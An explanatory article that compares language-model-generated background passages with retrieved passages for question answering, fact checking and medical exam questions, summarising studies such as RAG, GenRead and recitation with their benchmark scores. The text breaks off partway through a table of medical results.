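# Background knowledge written by a language model versus knowledge retrieved from external sources: accuracy, fabrication and cost

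## What is the difference between generating background knowledge and retrieving it?

In research on language models, background knowledge is text that a model reads before it answers a question. Retrieved background comes from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia, the web or a company's files. The system searches the collection and adds what it finds to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Generated background is a passage that a language model writes from its parametric knowledge, meaning what its weights store from training. A model then answers with that passage in its prompt, a method called generate-then-read. A simpler alternative to both is direct answering, in which the model answers without a background passage.

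Background matters most for knowledge-intensive tasks, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) defines as tasks that a person could not reasonably be expected to do without consulting an outside source. Summarising a supplied article is not one, since the article holds everything the summary needs. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) collects eleven datasets for knowledge-intensive tasks. In question answering, the system gets only a question. In fact checking, it gets a claim and must decide whether the evidence supports or refutes it. In informed dialogue, it must hold a conversation that requires knowledge of a topic, such as greyhounds.

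Generated background can help only with knowledge the model already has, while retrieved background can also supply facts missing from its weights because they are too recent, too obscure or private. Generation can still improve answers because a direct question sometimes fails to bring out a fact that is in the weights. *Generate Rather Than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The model got 20.9% right when asked directly and 28.0% when it first wrote itself a background passage, with no new information from outside.

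### One question, two routes

Yu and colleagues sent the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" down both routes. The accepted answers were Olympia and Elis.

Retrieval starts with preparation that happens once, before anyone asks about Zeus. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) built the retriever in this example, DPR, in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They took the English Wikipedia of December 2018, removed tables and lists, and split the articles into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title attached. A neural network then turned every passage into a list of 768 numbers, and an index stored the lists for fast search. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into 768 numbers too, the index returns the k passages that match best, and the system passes them to the reader, the model that produces the final answer.

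For Zeus, the top passage came from the article "Ancient Greek religion". The passage is about festivals in general and mentions in passing that the Olympic Games were "held at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia". The next passage was about the Theatre of Dionysus in Athens. None of the other nine retrieved passages contained the word Olympia.

Generating background knowledge requires no corpus or index. In the simplest version, the system sends the model the instruction "Generate a background document to answer the given question", followed by the question, and the model writes a passage. The system then sends a second prompt containing the passage and the question to get the answer. Given a prompt that included some sample questions and passages, InstructGPT wrote a passage on Zeus that opens "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia". The passage then places the city in the north-west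 of the Peloponnese and mentions the games held there every four years in the god's honour. Nine of ten passages from this version of the prompt contained "Olympia".

The generated passage is much easier to answer from, because to get "Olympia" from the retrieved one, the reader has to infer that a sanctuary at Olympia makes Zeus the patron of the place. The retrieved passage is easier to check, though, because it comes with an article title, a Wikipedia page number and a sentence to look up, while the generated passage gives no source. The generated passage also repeats whatever the question presupposes. Another passage from the same batch calls Olympia a city in its first sentence and a sanctuary in its second, and a reader can't tell from the text which it was.

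### How search finds a passage

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and discounts long passages, which match more words simply because they are long. Dense search, also called vector search, compares lists of numbers that represent the question and the passage. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score, called the dot product. Training raises this score for questions and passages that belong together. Karpukhin and colleagues give an example that favours each method. Dense search can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that calls Sauron a "villain", while keyword search has trouble doing so. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, keyword search found the rare name and the right passage, while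 dense search returned a biography of an unrelated Norwegian actor. On Natural Questions, dense search put an answer among its top twenty passages for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%, because annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

Many systems now run both BM25 and dense search, and *Hierarchical BM25* (2026) describes this hybrid search as standard practice. One common way to merge the two ranked lists is to score each passage 1/(60 + its rank) in each list and add the two scores, so that passages near the top of both lists score highest. Choosing one method per question would take less computation, but it is hard to do. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of search over program code, BM25 beat dense search on 24% of queries in one set and 21% in another, but none of the classifiers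 or language-model judges could predict from the query when it would.

Retrieval is also no longer a single lookup. A current model can search, read a little, rephrase and search again, which makes the choice of search method matter less. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, tested such a loop on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. An earlier system with GPT-5 had scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with a dense retriever. Hsu and colleagues kept GPT-5 and BM25, tuned the scoring for long documents, let the model page through as many as 1,000 results and gave it a separate tool for opening a document. The score rose to 74.6%. With GPT-5.5 it reached 83.1%, though there is no matching dense-retriever score for comparison.

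### What can serve as the outside source

Systems in research papers mostly search a text corpus, and the corpora have grown. The system in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), an entry in a shared evaluation of RAG systems, searches 921,892,634 chunks of text. A web search engine provides a corpus that someone else indexes and keeps current. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) adds two structured sources, relational databases and knowledge graphs. A relational database holds records in tables, and the system has to send it a formal query to get, for instance, a person's birthplace. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, so a search can follow the links. The agent in *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026) ranks the items in the graph by how well their text matches a query and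 then explores their neighbours. Private files, such as a firm's contracts or unpublished code, can be searched like any other corpus once someone has indexed them. Generated background is least useful for these files, since the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

### The formula both routes share

A single equation covers both methods:

p(a | q) = Σ_d p(a | d, q) · p(d | q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer and d is a background document. p(d | q) is the probability that the system comes up with document d for this question, p(a | d, q) is the probability that the reader gives answer a after reading d, and the sum runs over documents. In an invented example, the system gives one passage a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the reader answers "Olympia" with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The total probability of "Olympia" is 0.7 × 0.9 +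 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The two routes differ only in where d comes from. In retrieval, d belongs to a fixed set of texts that existed before the question, and p(d | q) comes from the search scores. In generation, d can be any text, and p(d | q) is the model's own probability of writing it. A retriever therefore cannot return a passage that is not in the corpus, and it returns something irrelevant when the corpus lacks the fact. A generator will usually produce something relevant, whether or not it is true. Replacing the documents updates a retriever with new facts, whereas a generator probably needs further training.

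In practice, systems don't compute the full sum. Lewis and colleagues kept the few best passages, ran the generator on each and weighted the results. Yu and colleagues, in their simplest setting, kept one passage, which the model generated by picking the most likely next word at each step. Many systems now paste all the retrieved passages into one prompt and generate once. Sunil and colleagues give the equation, but their algorithm does this too. In every version, the reader model's parametric knowledge still affects the answer through p(a | d, q). Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

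### How the methods developed

Interest in models as stores of fact took off in 2019 with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which tested models on fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". A conventional knowledge base answers the same question through a formal query, (Dante, born-in, X), but somebody has to build and populate it first. Google's BERT, with no special training for the task, ranked the right word in its top ten for 57.1% of a set of blanks made from quiz-style questions, against 63.5% for a purpose-built system. In 2020 Lewis and colleagues introduced the name RAG for a system that joined a text generator of 400 million parameters to the DPR index of Wikipedia. It scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, where a model of 11 billion parameters that answered without retrieval had scored 36.6%. *Generated Knowledge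 Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used no outside source. GPT-3 wrote up to twenty short statements per question, and a second model answered using the statement that made it most confident. On a test of everyday number facts, such as how many wings a penguin has, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5%. In 2022 Yu and colleagues extended the idea from common sense to encyclopedic facts, and from single statements to whole passages, with a method they named GenRead.

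### Exact match and recall@k

Most of these percentages are exact match scores, which are the share of answers that match an entry on a list of accepted answers, ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation. If the accepted answer is "Olympia", then "olympia" counts as correct but "Olympia in Greece" does not. Yu and colleagues found that their system was marked wrong for naming the actor Geoffrey Palmer because the list had only "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer".

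Recall@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the k passages contains an accepted answer, regardless of what the reader model then answers. For example, DPR's top passage contains "Olympia" for a question about Zeus, is the article on the Irish Sea for a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, and is about a Norwegian actor for a question about Thoros of Myr. The first two passages contain accepted answers, so Recall@1 is 67%. If the reader model answers "Olympia", "Irish Sea" and the Norwegian actor's name, exact match is also 67%. If it writes "Olympia in Greece" instead of "Olympia", exact match falls to 33%, even though the answer still names Olympia.

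Recall@k checks only whether a string is present. A generated passage that names Olympia for a false reason still counts as a hit, so a high score for generated background does not mean the background is accurate. Some studies also define recall differently. Hsu and colleagues use it to measure how many of the documents marked in advance as evidence were found by the search.

### Three conditions that studies blur

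Many studies compare a model "with search" and "without search". The version without search is nearly always direct answering, and a result of that kind says nothing about generate-then-read. Telling the methods apart takes three runs on the same questions. Yu and colleagues did this, and so did Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*. Here are their exact match scores on Natural Questions, with dense search as the retriever:

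| Condition | What the model sees when it answers | InstructGPT (Yu and colleagues) | GPT-4 (Ren and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question | 20.9% | 34.6% |
| Generate-then-read | The question and model-written background | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| RAG | The question and retrieved passages | 29.1% | 43.6% |

From the top row to the bottom, scores rise by about eight points for InstructGPT and nine for GPT-4 with retrieval. The middle row shows that InstructGPT gained seven of its eight points from background it wrote itself, while GPT-4 gained nothing from generated passages. The two columns are not directly comparable, because Ren and colleagues sampled 500 questions, supplied about ten passages for each, and had ChatGPT rather than GPT-4 write the generated ones.

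Papers also label these methods inconsistently. Lewis and colleagues call direct answering "closed-book", and Ren and colleagues call it the "normal setting". Ren and colleagues also list ChatGPT among their retrieval sources, as a "retriever" that draws on its own memory, so some rows under their heading of retrieval augmentation are generate-then-read. Retrieval can also be mistaken for generation. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, a model writes short hypothetical answer passages, but the system uses them only as search queries. This is RAG because all the text that serves as evidence comes from the index.

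## How is a model prompted to write its own background, and why does that help?

The basic version of generate-then-read uses one model and two prompts. For question answering, Yu and colleagues sent InstructGPT the instruction "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question", followed by the question. The words "from Wikipedia" don't give the model access to Wikipedia, but they probably make its output more like an encyclopedia article. For fact checking, the instruction was "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to support or refute the statement". The reading prompt used an instruction such as "Refer to the passage below and answer the following question with just one entity", which keeps the answer short enough for exact-match scoring.

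This setup is zero-shot, since neither prompt includes a worked example. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word each time, always produces the same passage for the same question, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. The same model wrote the passage and read it, so the gain over direct answering came from the extra step and not from a better model.

The wording of the prompts makes a modest difference. Three versions of the reading prompt scored 27.0%, 28.7% and 28.2% on Natural Questions, and the 28.0% in the table above is their average. For the generation prompt, thirty computer science students wrote alternatives, and the researchers scored each on 200 questions by how often the resulting passage contained an accepted answer. The instruction quoted above scored highest, at 66.0%. The tenth-best prompt, "Retrieve a Wikipedia article to address the posed question",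 scored 59.5%, although InstructGPT could not retrieve articles.

### Getting passages that differ

If a model writes only one passage and it is useless, the reader has no alternative. A retriever can return ten passages from ten different articles, so a later one may help if the first doesn't. To get ten passages from a model, Yu and colleagues first tried nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the smallest set of likely next words whose probabilities add up to 95%.

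The samples vary in wording but mostly not in content, because the same model writes every passage from the same prompt. For a question about what type of music Mozart composed, the accepted answers include opera, chamber music and ballet. Nine of ten sampled passages contained "chamber music", and none was credited with any other accepted answer. Several passages mention "operas", but evidently the plural didn't count. Repetition does more harm when the model is wrong. When asked for the name of the districts east of the Jordan River, InstructGPT wrote sample after sample about the West Bank, which is west of the river. Further samples from the same prompt would probably make the same mistake.

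Yu and colleagues' remedy is to vary the prompt, by placing different worked examples in it each time. They call this clustering-based prompting, and it has three steps:

1. The model writes one document for every question in a training set. Natural Questions has 79,168 of these. BM25 could fetch the documents from Wikipedia instead.
2. GPT-3 turns each question and its document into a list of 12,288 numbers, and an algorithm called K-means sorts the lists into K groups. K-means starts with K centre points, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
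3. For each group, the system draws n = 5 question-document pairs at random and puts them in the prompt ahead of the new question. The model then writes a document in the manner of those five. K groups make K different prompts and so K documents.

It is unclear what the members of a group have in common, and Yu and colleagues don't try to interpret the groups. But clustered prompts make the documents more varied. On the Zeus question, six of ten passages from plain sampling contained "Olympia", compared with nine from clustered prompts, one of which also named Elis. Recall@10 on Natural Questions rose from 66.2% to 70.9%.

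Yu and colleagues also tried drawing the five pairs at random from the whole training set. Averaged over three sets of questions, exact match was 54.9% with plain sampling, 56.1% with random pairs and 57.2% with clustered pairs. About half of the improvement therefore came from putting varied examples in the prompt, and the rest came from clustering.

This variant is not zero-shot, because it needs a training set of questions, though not their answers, and every prompt contains worked examples. The reader in these tests was also a different model, with 3 billion parameters, which Yu and colleagues had trained on question-answer pairs. The 57.2% is therefore not comparable with the 28.0% from the two plain prompts.

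### What related methods have the model write

Several other methods also have the model write text before it answers, and they differ mainly in the kind of text. In Liu and colleagues' generated knowledge prompting, the model writes short statements instead of a passage. In chain-of-thought prompting, it writes intermediate reasoning steps, prompted by a few human-written examples or by an instruction such as "Let's think step by step!". These steps work towards a particular answer, while a background passage describes the topic and leaves the answer to the next step.

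Recitation prompts a model to write text as close as possible to something it read in training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, gave models around five worked examples, each pairing a question with a real passage that supports the answer. The model then recited a passage for the new question and answered from it. The system did this twenty times per question and took the most common answer. For questions that need two facts, the model wrote two recitations in a row, so that the second could build on the first. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored 20.5% with direct answering, 23.7% with chain-of-thought and 26.5% with recitation. Chain-of-thought also used twenty samples and a vote, so its comparison with recitation is fair.

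Sun and colleagues also ran into the repetition problem but solved it differently. Random sampling makes passages more varied but also makes false facts more likely, so they randomized the choice of topic instead. The model first samples several "passage hints", each made up of an article's title, its section headings and a paragraph number, such as "Child support — Compliance and enforcement issues — Enforcement — Paragraph #2". The system drops duplicate hints, and the model writes a paragraph for each remaining hint with greedy decoding. The model needed extra training to do this, because ordinary training text usually leaves out the section headings. On Natural Questions, PaLM scored 25.8% with direct answering, 28.7% with plain recitation and 32.2% with hints.

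The two-stage method of Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, resembles GenRead, but its prompt includes ten training examples that DPR picks for their similarity to the question. The system generates eight passages, answers from each and takes a vote. When asked directly which sitcom star appeared in the film *The Object of My Affection*, the model answered "Ross Hatley". Different generated passages led it to Jennifer Aniston, Paul Rudd, Christine Baranski and Lisa Kudrow, and the vote correctly settled on Aniston.

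Here are their exact match scores for a model with 530 billion parameters:

| Condition | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 55.3% | 23.0% |
| One generated passage | 56.3% | 29.5% |
| Eight generated passages and a vote | 68.6% | 42.0% |

On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, one generated passage raised the score by one point and voting added twelve. The passage helped more on Natural Questions, but voting still accounted for most of the gain. Direct answering was tested without voting, so the table doesn't show how much eight votes would have added without any passages. The method also uses some outside text, because the examples in the prompt include real Wikipedia passages about similar questions.

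Voting has limits too. Sun and colleagues examined the errors of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, on TriviaQA. It got 53.4% of the questions right. For 21.1%, none of the twenty recitations contained the answer. For another 19.8%, at least one of the twenty final answers was right, but a wrong answer got more votes.

### Why writing first can help when nothing new comes in

These gains are possible because a model's probabilities aren't perfectly consistent. How likely it is to produce a fact depends heavily on the text that comes before it. If its probabilities were consistent, the formula that generation and retrieval share, summed over every passage the model might write, would give exactly the probability it assigns to the answer when asked directly. Writing a passage first would then change nothing on average.

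Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous number of documents. Writing a document about Zeus is closer to what the model practised than answering a bare question with one word, so more of what the weights store comes out in the document. Sun and colleagues give the same explanation with an analogy to a closed-book exam. A student asked for the tenth decimal of π has almost certainly never read a sentence stating it, but may well have memorised 3.1415926535, and can write that down and count to the tenth decimal, 5.

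Both explanations are arguments, not measured results. Testing them requires separating the facts a model lacks from those it has but fails to produce.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, each connecting two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where Oasis played its first gig. A language model with web search extracted the facts, wrote ten questions about each and threw out ambiguous ones, and the researchers checked the result by hand. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking (text that a model writes to itself before it answers). They asked each model every question eight times, and the model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

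In the study, a model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of two tests. In one test, the model has to continue the text of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before the key name or date. In the other, it receives the same text with the last sentence replaced by a question. Thinking is turned off in both tests so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts.

A model *knows* a fact if it answers each of four plain questions about it correctly more than half the time, with no article text. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, two questions ask in different words where Oasis played its first gig, and the other two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Encoding a fact requires the model to pass at least one of the encoding tests by answering correctly more than half the time.

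The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. Larger models encode more facts. For example, Google's small Gemma 3 models failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters, but only 23% at 27 billion. Recall did not improve as much, and a growing share of the larger models' errors involved facts they had encoded.

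Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. This difference is the best evidence in the study that thinking brings out stored facts. If thinking only improved guessing, it would probably help more evenly. The questions also need no chain of deductions, so there is little to reason through. And when Calderon and colleagues offered the answer among multiple choices, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but failed to produce it.

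Some of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how they are defined. Passing one of two tests with about a hundred words of context is much easier than passing four of four without any, and a model that reliably answers three of the four counts as not knowing the fact. The facts all come from Wikipedia, which models have probably seen many times, so the 95–98% figure is weak evidence about a firm's contracts or last week's news.

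Calderon and colleagues tested thinking and did not have a model write a background passage, so applying their result to generate-then-read is an inference, though a fair one given how the encoding test works.

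## Does generated background match retrieved passages on standard tests?

To replace search, generated background has to help the reader model as much as retrieved passages do, not just improve on direct answering. It has often done so on the question sets that researchers use most. But nearly all of the evidence comes from models and retrievers released between 2020 and 2024, and which approach does better depends on the question set, the retriever and the number of passages.

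### One passage per question

In 2022 Yu and colleagues gave InstructGPT one background passage per question and varied only where the passage came from. Besides Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they used WebQuestions, a set of questions that Google's autocomplete suggested, with answers from a database of facts called Freebase. InstructGPT wrote some of the passages itself. The others came from Google search or from one of three retrievers that searched Wikipedia: BM25, DPR and Contriever, a dense retriever that learns without question-answer pairs. Only DPR had trained on these question sets. These are the exact match scores, and each score with a passage is an average over three wordings of the reading prompt:

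| Background | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answering) | 20.9% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
| Generated by InstructGPT | 28.0% | 59.0% | 24.6% |
| Retrieved, Google search | 28.8% | 58.8% | 20.4% |
| Retrieved, DPR | 29.1% | 53.8% | 20.2% |
| Retrieved, BM25 | 19.7% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Retrieved, Contriever | 18.0% | 51.3% | 16.6% |

Generated passages beat direct answering on all three test sets, by an average of 4.9 points. Yu and colleagues give 6.9 in their text, but their table does not support that figure. Generated passages scored about the same as Google's passages on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Natural Questions has 3,610 test questions, so chance can move a score of 28% by about 1.5 points, and the leads of 0.8 points for Google and 1.1 for DPR could both be due to chance. On WebQuestions, generated passages led by about four points, and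 they led under all three reading prompts.

The retrieval scores are low partly because the model was given only one passage per question, which is a minimal form of RAG. On TriviaQA, InstructGPT did worse with a Wikipedia passage than without one, whichever retriever was used. DPR's top passage contained an accepted answer for only 53.2% of the questions, while InstructGPT could answer 57.5% without a passage. A prompt that tells the model to answer from the passage can therefore make it miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. GPT-4 did better with retrieval in Ren and colleagues' test, which supplied about ten passages per question.

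### Ten passages and a trained reader

Yu and colleagues also gave retrieval more chances to supply the answer by passing ten passages to the trained 3-billion-parameter reader from their tests of clustered prompts. The reader, a Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) model, processes each passage separately alongside the question, then draws on all of them as it writes the answer.

| Source of the ten passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
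|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, DPR | 50.1% | 66.3% | 50.8% |
| Retrieved, Google search | 45.0% | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Generated, plain sampling | 42.6% | 69.6% | 52.6% |
| Generated, clustered prompts | 45.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% |

With clustered prompts, generated passages scored 5.3 points higher than passages retrieved by DPR on TriviaQA and 3.6 points higher on WebQuestions, but 4.5 points lower on Natural Questions. With plain sampling, they scored slightly below Google's passages on all three tests, so their lead over Google depends on the clustered prompts.

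Yu and colleagues attribute the loss on Natural Questions to answers that change over time. They cite an estimate that this affects about 16.5% of the questions. The accepted answers match Wikipedia as of December 2018, the version DPR searched. For a question about who has the most followers on Instagram, the only accepted answer is Selena Gomez. The generated passages led the reader model to answer Cristiano Ronaldo, which was correct by 2022 but was marked wrong.

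Two figures support this explanation. Google's passages, which were also newer than 2018, scored 45.0%, almost the same as the generated ones. In an earlier experiment cited by Yu and colleagues, replacing the 2018 Wikipedia with a 2021 version lowered another system's score by 4.4 points, close to the gap here. However, Yu and colleagues did not rescore all the answers against an updated list, and the corrected labels they rely on are unreliable. One accepts 1984 as a year when the United States stayed away from the Olympics, although Los Angeles hosted the summer games that year.

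They also read 100 of their system's answers on Natural Questions, and 49 matched the accepted list. They attributed 29 of the mismatches to faults in the question set, 13 involving dates and 16 involving incomplete answer lists, and counted the other 22 as real errors. They didn't run the same check on answers from retrieved passages, so it is unclear how much of the gap a corrected list would close.

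The quality of generated passages depends heavily on the generator's size. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of InstructGPT, from 150 million to 175 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and only the largest wrote passages that beat DPR's. On TriviaQA, passages from OPT, an openly released model, gave 62.1%, below DPR's 66.3%, while passages from OpenAI's Codex gave 72.6%. Writing passages before answering can still help a small model. Su and colleagues used this method to raise the TriviaQA score of a model with 357 million parameters from 11.7% to 28.5%, still far below any of the retrieval systems.

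Su and colleagues' 530-billion-parameter model competed with retrieval when it used eight generated passages and a vote. They reported 68.6% on TriviaQA, against 68.0% for Lewis and colleagues' RAG system, and called the two on par. But Yu and colleagues credit the same RAG system with only 56.1%, probably because TriviaQA has two test sets, a full one of 11,313 questions and a smaller one of 7,993 linked to Wikipedia. The smaller set seems to be easier, since GPT-3 scored 64.3% on it and 49.2% on the full set. Su and colleagues used the full set, so if the 68.0% is from the smaller set, their system was well ahead of RAG. On Natural Questions, their system scored 42.0%, against 44.5% for RAG and 51.4% for FiD with 100 retrieved passages. The readers in those retrieval systems had only 400 and 770 million parameters, so the comparison is also between a very large model and much smaller ones.

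### Longer lists favour retrieval

*From Retrieval to Generation* (Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) compared GenRead's passages with those of five retrievers that again searched the December 2018 Wikipedia. The best retriever on most measures was MSS-DPR, a version of DPR with extra pretraining on filling in missing names and dates. The table gives recall@k for lists of different lengths.

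| Question set | Generated, k = 1 | MSS-DPR, k = 1 | Generated, k = 10 | MSS-DPR, k = 10 | MSS-DPR, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 45.8% | 50.2% | 71.2% | 77.5% | 88.1% |
| TriviaQA | 69.4% | 61.6% | 82.9% | 79.2% | 86.6% |
| WebQuestions | 51.0% | 44.2% | 73.2% | 71.7% | 84.6% |

On TriviaQA and WebQuestions, a single generated passage is more likely to contain the answer than a single retrieved one. The lead is smaller with ten passages of each, and 100 retrieved passages contain the answer more often than ten generated ones on every test set. Abdallah and colleagues stopped at ten generated passages because more would cost more and mostly repeat the same content. Recall@100 somewhat overstates how well retrieval does, since a longer list is more likely to contain the answer string by chance, in a passage about something else.

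They then gave the passages to Llama models with 8 billion parameters, without training them for the task. These are the exact match scores:

| Reader | Background | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Generated | 24.7% | 52.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 | Retrieved, DPR | 28.1% | 45.9% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3 | Retrieved, BM25 | 14.9% | 42.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | Generated | 21.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
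| Llama 3.1 | Retrieved, DPR | 23.2% | 43.6% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | Retrieved, BM25 | 12.8% | 40.1% | 9.3% |

Generated passages clearly beat DPR's on TriviaQA and lost to them on Natural Questions, as they had with FiD. On WebQuestions, DPR's passages did better with Llama 3 and tied with Llama 3.1. BM25's passages came last on every dataset, by about ten points on Natural Questions, so generated passages would have appeared better on every test if BM25 had been the only retriever. Abdallah and colleagues did not test the Llama models without passages, so we can't tell whether some of these passages lowered their accuracy, as Wikipedia passages did for InstructGPT on TriviaQA.

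### Predicting ordinary text

Retrieval wins clearly when the task is to continue a text and not to answer a question. Abdallah and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts each word from what comes before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | context) )

Here N is the number of words, wᵢ is the i-th word, and p(wᵢ | context) is the probability the model gave to that word. A perplexity of 20 means the model's average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. The test text was WikiText-103, a collection of long Wikipedia articles. Before each prediction, the model also received either a Wikipedia passage retrieved by BM25 or a passage written by Llama (70 billion parameters) or GPT-3.5.

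With no extra context, GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, had a perplexity of 20.0 (lower is better). A retrieved passage lowered it to 16.6, while a passage from GPT-3.5 raised it to 21.5 and one from Llama raised it to 24.9. Retrieved passages also lowered perplexity, and generated passages raised it, for all thirteen models in the test.

A question indicates which fact is needed, so a model can generate background about that fact. The first half of an article doesn't indicate which facts come next, so a generated passage is likely to be on the right topic but get the particular names, dates and phrasing wrong. The test also suits retrieval because the text to be predicted and the collection that BM25 searched both come from Wikipedia, so some retrieved passages may overlap with the article itself.

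### Why a generated passage can be easier to use

A generator has the whole question in its prompt as it writes each word, so its passage tends to address what the question needs, whereas a dense retriever processes the question and each passage separately. Generated passages also avoid the arbitrary breaks in DPR's passages, which are cut every 100 words regardless of content. When asked who played the judge in *Good Will Hunting*, DPR returned a passage that opens with an unrelated sentence about matrices, followed by the start of the film's entry, which names its stars but not the actor who played the judge.

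Yu and colleagues tested whether FiD finds answers more easily in generated passages than in retrieved ones. They kept only the questions for which both sets of passages contained an accepted answer, and measured how often FiD answered correctly. On TriviaQA, it answered 86.8% correctly from passages generated with clustered prompts and 80.2% from DPR's passages. The gap was smaller on WebQuestions (66.7% against 63.3%) and under one percentage point on Natural Questions (64.0% against 63.1%). With passages generated by plain sampling, FiD did worse on Natural Questions than with DPR's, at 58.7%.

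Clear writing is probably only part of the reason. Generated passages also repeat the answer more often. For the question about Zeus, nine of ten named Olympia. Repetition makes a name easy for the reader to choose, however well or badly the passages are written, and it would push the reader just as strongly towards a false name.

### Fact checking, conversation and common sense

Generated and retrieved passages lead to similar accuracy in fact checking, with search slightly ahead. Yu and colleagues tested both on FEVER, a large set of claims to mark as supported or refuted, and Fool Me Twice (FM2), a set of claims that players of a game wrote to trick one another. On FEVER, InstructGPT judged 77.6% of claims correctly when answering directly, 80.4% with a generated passage, 79.8% with one from DPR and 82.9% with one from Google. On FM2, it judged 59.4% correctly when answering directly and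 between 65% and 67% with either a generated or a retrieved passage. The gap was narrower with trained FiD readers, which scored 89.6% with generated passages and 90.2% with retrieved ones on FEVER, and 77.8% and 77.6% on FM2.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to claims being easier to search for than questions. "Olympia was the site of the ancient Games" shares its meaning and most of its words with the passage that would confirm it, while a question leaves out the answer that the passage has to supply.

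The conversation test was Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one speaker has to base each remark on a sentence from Wikipedia. The score, F1, measures how many words a system's reply shares with the reply a person actually gave. Without training, every condition scored between 14.8 and 15.8, including the one with no background, so the scores did not distinguish the methods. Trained readers scored 19.1 with generated passages and 17.5 with retrieved ones. F1 doesn't measure accuracy, however, and a generated passage that stays on the subject of the last remark could raise it without adding a correct fact.

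The clearest result for common sense comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that generated statements raised accuracy on everyday number facts by about eight points over a model that answered without them. Encyclopedias seldom state that a penguin has two wings, so a Wikipedia search has less to offer for such facts.

### Medical exam questions

Medicine is a harder case because the facts are specialised. In *To Generate or to Retrieve?*, Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues (2024) built a generate-then-read system called MedGENIE and tested it on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The MedQA questions follow the US medical licensing exam and describe a patient at length. The MedMCQA questions come from entrance exams for Indian medical schools. The third set is the nine medical subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models.

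The generator was PMC-LLaMA, a model with 13 billion parameters that its developers had trained further on 4.8 million academic papers and 30,000 medical books. For each question it wrote five passages of about 200 words. Three of them drew on the question and its answer options, and two on the question alone. Frisoni and colleagues deleted any phrase in which the generator guessed at the answer, and then gave the passages to a different, general-purpose reader. For the retrieval baseline they searched MedWiki, a collection of 293,593 medical articles from Wikipedia. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

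| Reader | Background | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | None | 36.9% | 35.0% | 49.3% |
| | Retrieved | 37.2% | 37.2% | 52.0% |
| | Generated | 52.6% | 44.8% | 58.8% |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | None | 49.3% | 43.4% | 60.7% |
| | Retrieved | 50.5% | 47.0% | 66.9% |
| | Generated | 59.7% | 51.0% | 66.1% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | None | 55.1% | 53.5% | 70.3% |
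| | Generated | 64.7% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
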